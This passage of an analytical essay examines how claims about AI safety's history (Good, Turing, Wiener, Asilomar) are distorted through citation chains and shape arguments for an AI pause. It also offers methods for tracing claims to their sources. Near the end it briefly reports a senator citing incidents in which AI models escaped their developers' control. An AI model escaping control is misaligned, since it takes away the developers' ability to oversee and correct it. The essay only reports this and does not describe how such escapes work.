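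Greenberg showed that the claim's reputation rested on less evidence than the number of citations suggested, but he did not test whether the claim was true. He also chose one belief in one specialty, so his results can't show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar map of the literature on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. It reports 51 follow-up studies whose authors mostly cited one another, while an article questioning whether the operation worked received two citations. The paper was written by people already sceptical of the operation, and it describes a "feeding frenzy" among "believers", but its tone doesn't affect the citation count.

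Sometimes a repeated claim has no traceable primary source. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* discusses an attempt to trace a claim about how often doctors die by suicide. The researchers could not find a single primary source for it. Each chain of citations ended at a paper that made the claim without a reference, one that didn't seem to make the claim, or one they could not get hold of.

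The literature on the history of AI safety is much smaller, but it has similar bottlenecks. Muehlhauser's timeline and the opening chapter of Bostrom's book would probably be central in a map like Greenberg's. When one of these sources is right, it keeps many later writers right, as Bostrom's chapter did with the proviso, but people who rely on them are unlikely to notice omissions, such as the absence of Wiener from Muehlhauser's timeline.

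### Machine-written summaries and invented references

People cited imaginary sources long before AI could write. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources behind a medical claim might be misquoted, unreliable and "occasionally even imaginary". Language models have made such references much easier to produce, because a model can generate a plausible author, title and journal for an article that does not exist.

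Baethge and Jergas wrote in 2025 that authors who rely on AI uncritically may add new quotation errors, and that a model trained on the written record may repeat old ones, but that AI can also help editors check references. They thought it impossible to predict whether the harm or the benefit would be larger. The quotations in their review date from 1984 to 2022, so 16.9 per cent is essentially a human error rate, and they suggested that it might be among the last estimates "largely unafflicted by AI".

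An invented reference is easier to catch than a shortened quotation. A search of a library catalogue or the journal's contents will usually expose an invented reference, but finding a qualification missing from a quotation requires reading the original page. If several papers cite the same nonexistent article, the citation very likely spread by copying or came from the same model, so a version of Simkin and Roychowdhury's test still works.

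Machine-written summaries are harder to deal with because they describe real works. An online bibliography lists Good (1986), *Ethical machines*, an article first published in 1982, with a summary that ends with the label "AI-generated abstract". The summary may well be fair, and labelling it is good practice. But authors usually write their own abstracts, so if somebody copies this one without the label, it will look like Good's own account of his article. A later writer could then quote him as calling ethical machines "a necessary progression of artificial intelligence", with no misprint to reveal the mistake.

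Most pages have no such label. The web address of Boys Who Cried AI belongs to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions to an AI, but this doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote the entry on Good. Either could have made the mistake about his job, and it can be found the same way in both cases.

### Tracing a claim

Gray's account of Good shows how to trace a claim in practice.

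1. Write down the claim exactly as the latest account makes it. Gray's is that Good wanted the machine in 1965 and had radically changed his position by 1998.
2. Go back one source at a time, and note the wording and the date at each step. Gray was reviewing Barrat, who quotes both the 1965 chapter and the 1998 note.
3. Read the original passage to the end of the paragraph, including the references. The proviso is in the same sentence that Gray quotes.
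4. Come forward again to find where the error began. Barrat has dots where Gray has a full stop, so the unmarked cut was probably made by Gray or his editor.
5. Count the separate routes to the original instead of the number of pages. Gray and Roanoke both lead back to Barrat, so together they add nothing to his testimony.

If the trail runs out before it reaches an original, the verdict is "unsupported".

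The last step depends on recognising when two sources contain the same text. The best sign is a shared mistake, especially an odd one. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists Good's chapter as about the first "Untraintelligent Machine". If that word turned up in a second bibliography, copying would be almost certain. The abstract for Good's chapter in one online bibliography contains the ungrammatical phrase "both needs embodiment", and the abstract at Organism Earth has the same phrase in the same sentence, so anyone who cited both would be citing one text twice.

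The overlap in material is also good evidence that Gray drew on Barrat. Gray opens with the line about survival, which Barrat says people neglect, and soon follows it with the note that Barrat made public. Few people would choose that combination from reading Good.

Other resemblances prove very little. Gray and Graphcore both write "ultra-intelligent" with a hyphen, but many publications would add one as a matter of style. Orion's Arm and Organism Earth both end the quotation at "need ever make", but the original has a comma there, which makes it the obvious place to cut.

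Two writers who copy Good's sentence accurately from Bostrom will produce the same quotation as two who looked it up in the original, so the lack of a shared mistake doesn't show that they worked independently. A detail that the suspected source lacks, such as the dots in Koch's quotation, is better evidence of independence.

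## What distorted origin stories do to strategy

Tracing a claim to its source takes time, and that time is wasted if the answer wouldn't change what anyone does. People certainly use stories about AI safety's past in their arguments, but it is much harder to show that a story changed what someone did, because people usually had other reasons as well.

A distorted history could plausibly affect strategy in four ways. Stories about famous people who gave early warnings may make the danger seem more certain or urgent. The story that a few people spoke up while the rest of their profession was indifferent may influence whom AI safety researchers treat as allies. A simplified account of the Asilomar conference may lead people to favor expert self-regulation and voluntary pauses too much. Leaving out failed forecasts may make new ones look more trustworthy.

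The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is a good test case. It asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and it collected more than 31,000 signatures.

### Famous warners

The pause letter doesn't mention Wiener, Turing or Good. Its main footnote on the risks lists twelve works, the oldest of which is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Correcting the history of the 1950s and 1960s would not affect its argument.

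Politicians who want to slow AI down also tend to quote living people. On 29 January, Lord Hunt opened a House of Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI. He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the government's own AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes British parliamentary debates. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax had begun a similar debate with a warning from the head of MI5, the British security service (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

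Living experts are better witnesses than the pioneers because they have seen today's systems, but they may also have a commercial interest in what they say. The newsletter *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI.

The pioneers still appear in articles that explain where an idea came from. When Anthropic published those warnings in June 2026, the technology site Stuff told readers that Good, Turing's colleague at Bletchley Park, had "warned in the mid-1960s" of an intelligence explosion. The corrected history strengthens the point that the idea is old, because Good had described the explosion by 1958. But readers may also take the quote to mean that a great codebreaker wanted people to hold back, and the correction undermines that reading, because Good opens his 1965 chapter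 by urging people to build the machine soon.

Forgetting the history can mislead people too. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark asks what happens if a technology can generate its own ideas for improving itself, and adds, "That's a new concept," but the concept is at least 68 years old. Clark may have meant that nobody had dealt with it in practice before, which is a better reason for urgency than the idea being new.

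Small errors can also lend authority. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky at "UC Berkeley's Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The institute is in Berkeley but isn't part of the university, so the description wrongly implies that Yudkowsky had an academic post.

A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, suggested that its long list of early authors could "signal to the casual reader" that publications on the subject went back many decades. The commenter expected the list to impress people, but the comment isn't evidence that it did. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same argument about AI risk, mentioning Turing and Wiener in only one version, and asking how worried each group was.

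### Allies

The pause letter's list of evidence begins with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. According to Blue and Hogan, the four quickly published a statement denouncing the letter. They objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

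The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called discrimination, misinformation and other present harms "deeply concerning" and said that work on present and future dangers was not "mutually exclusive". This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the letter's language.

There is no good evidence that an origin story caused this quarrel. The letter does not describe lone voices or an indifferent profession, and the two sides had real disagreements about what AI could do and whom to blame. The effect on alliances is therefore plausible but undocumented.

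The story that AI researchers ignored the danger until 2000 could discourage people from looking among them for help or considered objections. It implies that Arthur Samuel never thought about the problem, when in fact he thought about it and disagreed. Wiener wrote a great deal about lost jobs and about people using machines to control others, so researchers on present-day harms can claim him as a predecessor as fairly as anyone in AI safety can. The story obscures this by making superintelligence seem like the original worry and present harms like a later distraction.

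Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they believe the whole field grew out of a few utopian ideologies, they may dismiss engineers who never held any of those beliefs.

The two camps evidently don't need to agree about the past to work together. Since 2023 the Future of Life Institute has worked with people outside its usual circle. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the campaign group Encode Justice on both "present harms and emerging threats". Its March 2026 declaration is about companies replacing workers and concentrating power.

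Campaigners may also need the lone voices less now. In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the case for a ban on superintelligence relies on scientists who are "neither outsiders nor doom mongers", among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Correcting the history of the 1960s would not affect this argument, but continuing disagreement among experts weakens it. In the January debate, Lord Tarassenko pointed out that Hinton thinks superintelligence may be close, while Yann LeCun thinks it is a long way off.

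### Asilomar as a model

When the Future of Life Institute answered questions about its letter, its reply to "Have we really done something like this before?" was "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." The institute dated the hazards to "the 60's and 70's", although the pause began in July 1974. It said the conference let scientists and government experts prohibit some experiments and write rules for others, but left out the federal grant conditions and city ordinances that made the rules binding.

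The letter itself cites different precedents. In a footnote to the claim that society has "hit pause" on other technologies, the institute listed human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, gain-of-function research (which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. Eugenics is an odd choice because it was not paused for a few months while experts wrote safety protocols. Restraint also failed in one of the listed cases. Blue and Hogan mention that scientists met in 2015 to discuss editing inherited human genes, and three years later He Jiankui edited human embryos.

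The corrected history of Asilomar weakens the case for the letter but doesn't refute it. The biologists showed that a voluntary pause of several months can hold, but not that one would hold among competing companies. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, a 2023 article about the letter, acknowledges that most AI scientists work for private companies, but still concludes that biotechnology is "a model to which the AI field could well aspire".

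The letter's policy also relied less on self-regulation than its chosen precedent did. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and called for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability. Blue and Hogan criticise it for assuming that industry would lead in shaping the rules. That criticism is only partly fair, because the letter states that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

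People can use the same meeting to argue for the opposite policy. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that AI needs strong government regulation. It misdates recombinant DNA technology to the 1950s and 1960s, but explains that the scientists wanted to avoid legislation. It isn't fully independent of the Quartz article, since both contain the sentence "The 1975 guidelines spread in a way that welcomed oversight."

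The best-documented effect of the Asilomar story is on meetings. Blue and Hogan list later attempts to apply the model to synthetic biology, climate engineering and gene editing, and Paul Berg himself helped to organise the 2015 meeting. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a gathering at Asilomar in April where more than 100 experts discussed how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. The venue alone is weak evidence of the story's influence, since the organisers may have chosen Asilomar because it is a pleasant place for a conference.

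The comparison became popular again in autumn 2026. In September, Bond, Neely and Nadworny reported in *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (2026) that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined calls to slow down. In October, Fountain asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example, and the next day KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) offered a similar lesson. Fountain described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

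Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a more exact term, but it may be the wrong one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by continuing even if it knows the others have stopped, so getting them all to stop requires some penalty for continuing. The laboratories may instead be in an assurance game, where each would prefer to stop if the others did and continues only because it can't be sure they will. Reliable inspection could then be enough to get them to stop.

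In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic described its own position as an assurance game, saying it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that governments and companies would have strong incentives to cheat and that nobody could force a powerful state to comply even if inspectors caught it cheating.

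The events of 1974 can't settle this disagreement. Biologists honoured their pause even though there were no penalties for breaking it, which suggests that most of them were willing to stop if others did. Whether AI companies and governments are also willing depends on what they stand to gain by continuing, and we need current evidence to judge that.

At least one government has not adopted self-regulation by experts. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments". He wanted independent experts to check that developers were managing the risks.

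### Missing failures

Muehlhauser says in the introduction to his timeline that he left out predictions of when AI would arrive. This is a reasonable rule for a history of ideas, but it makes the people on the list look more prescient than they were. The timeline includes Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion but omits his view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000. If twenty people make predictions and eight of them are right, a list of only those eight shows a perfect record, although the true success rate is 40 per cent.

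The pause letter depended very little on anyone's record as a forecaster. It gave no date for human-level AI. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute said only that such AI was possible, and "sooner than many expected", and admitted it could be wrong.

Clark told Axios in May 2026 that it was "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so without help. Good's failed forecast is relevant to judging Clark's, though Clark was predicting something more limited.

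Good's failure counts against Clark only a little, because Clark has much better evidence, including measurements of a kind Good didn't have. Anthropic reports that in about a year, the length of software task its models could complete about half the time rose from an hour and a half to 12 hours, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. That is three doublings, and three more by spring 2027 would bring the length to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

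The old failures are more relevant when a forecast moves from a measured trend to an ability that nobody has measured. Anthropic admits that its models are still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on, and that more computing power and data might not produce this ability. It also describes a future in which progress stalls, but considers it unlikely because none of the trends it tracks has slowed yet. Herbert Simon and others also saw real progress and expected the remaining problems to be solved within a couple of decades. A record that included their forecasts would be a good reason to widen the range around 2028.

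Anthropic's policy argument would still hold if the range of possible dates were wider. Anthropic wants to start building a way to verify a pause, and if this takes years, it makes sense to begin even if self-improving AI arrives well after 2028. A wider range would be a bigger problem for a plan that depended on the date being right.

A fair record needs to include the reassurances that proved wrong as well as the alarmists' mistakes. For example, the AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 were calm partly because progress had been disappointing.

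### Comparing several precedents

In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that people too often rely on a single comparison, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. They advise policymakers to compare several cases and study differences as well as similarities. Their own cases are nuclear weapons, biomedical research and forensic science.

The table includes some of their examples and some from the recent debates.

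| Precedent | Who uses it | What it suggests | What a short version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977 | Future of Life Institute, Quartz | Scientists can agree to pause. | Funders and cities enforced the later rules. |
| The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Anthropic | Rival states can inspect each other. | The United States withdrew in 2019. |
| The Warnock committee on embryo research, 1982 to 1984 | Lord Hunt | Limits can come before the ability to break them. | It took an Act of Parliament to make the limit binding. |
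| Silence about nuclear fission, from 1939 | Aidinoff and Kaiser | Voluntary restraint can alert a rival. | Some physicists had refused to stop publishing. |
| The lie detector, from 1921 | Aidinoff and Kaiser | Courts can keep out an unreliable technology. | Employers went on using it. |

Nuclear fission research is a useful counterweight to Asilomar. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing their results on fission because they could help someone build a bomb. When that failed, he tried to get journals to accept papers but delay printing them. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission were becoming scarce, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously. A secret pause in AI research could have the same effect, which is a good reason to make any pause public.

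A rule can work in one place and fail in another. American judges began rejecting lie-detector evidence in the 1920s, but by 1983 people outside the federal government were giving more than a million of the tests a year for hiring decisions alone. Someone who studied only the courts would think the rule had succeeded.

Aidinoff and Kaiser expand the story of Asilomar to include citizens' debates over local rules on recombinant DNA in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities. They conclude that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. That is a very strong claim to base on three cases, and later in the chapter they say more cautiously that voluntary moratoriums have "rarely (if ever)" been sufficient.

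New precedents need checking as well. Lord Hunt told the Lords that the Warnock committee had helped to set a standard for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) long before science made it possible, but the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before the committee was set up. His argument does hold for the committee's 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory, which came long before anyone could grow them for that long.

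Even a good precedent may have no effect. Clement-Jones (2026, *Superintelligent AI*) said in the same debate that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach to AI eight years earlier, and that governments had not followed it.

### Does the history matter?

Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who said so first, or on whether Turing was serious when he warned about it. People can argue for a pause without any origin story. In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the American senator Bernie Sanders based his case on recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control, and on the companies' own promises to stop in certain circumstances (Sanders, 2026).

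Those promises are also history, though, and much more depends on them than on anything Turing said. Sanders quoted one from 2023 and two from 2025. Anyone repeating his argument should first check the full wording of each promise and whether the company has since changed it.

Another defence of simplified history is that it motivates people to do useful work, and it may well do so. An organiser who thinks the biologists averted a disaster may hold a useful meeting, and few people would read a long account of laboratory containment first. But a story that leaves out the awkward parts stops motivating people when an opponent brings them up. The fuller story of Asilomar is inspiring enough, since scientists did stop work they thought dangerous and a city wrote its own rules without driving the industry away.

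The most practical objection to such history is that it does little to help anyone decide what to do, as Wei Dai argued about Muehlhauser's timeline. Muehlhauser replied that the search helped reduce hero worship, showed how often people reach an idea independently, and offered a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere. He admitted that he had not found one.

So Wei Dai was right about that search as far as new ideas go, but Muehlhauser's reply is stronger on whom to trust. If several people thought of the intelligence explosion, being early is weak evidence of unusual judgment, and nobody should get extra influence over strategy because of it. The same applies to the sceptics, who also had respected predecessors.

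### How much checking is enough

A quick way to test how much an argument depends on a historical claim is to delete the claim and reread the argument. Turing does not appear in the pause letter, so its argument doesn't depend on him. But the institute's claim that society has done this before would be considerably weaker without Asilomar.

The value of a check also depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is seriously wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error in time to change the decision, *L* the loss from acting on the mistake, and *C* the resources spent on checking, measured in the same units as *L*. The check is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*.

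Medical citations are seriously wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If that rate applied here, and a check had an even chance of preventing the mistake, *p* × *q* would be 0.04. An hour of checking would then be worthwhile whenever acting on the mistake would waste more than 25 hours of work. These figures are rough, but they don't need to be exact because the losses in question differ so much.

Someone who mentions the date of Good's chapter in the introduction to a technical paper needs only a few minutes with the chapter's title page and first footnote. Anyone quoting Wiener or Turing to show what he believed should read the whole article or talk, which takes an hour or two. Someone who proposes a pause without inspections or penalties because the biologists managed without them should spend weeks on the records of 1974 and 1975, the critics' accounts and several other attempts at restraint,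 including some that failed.
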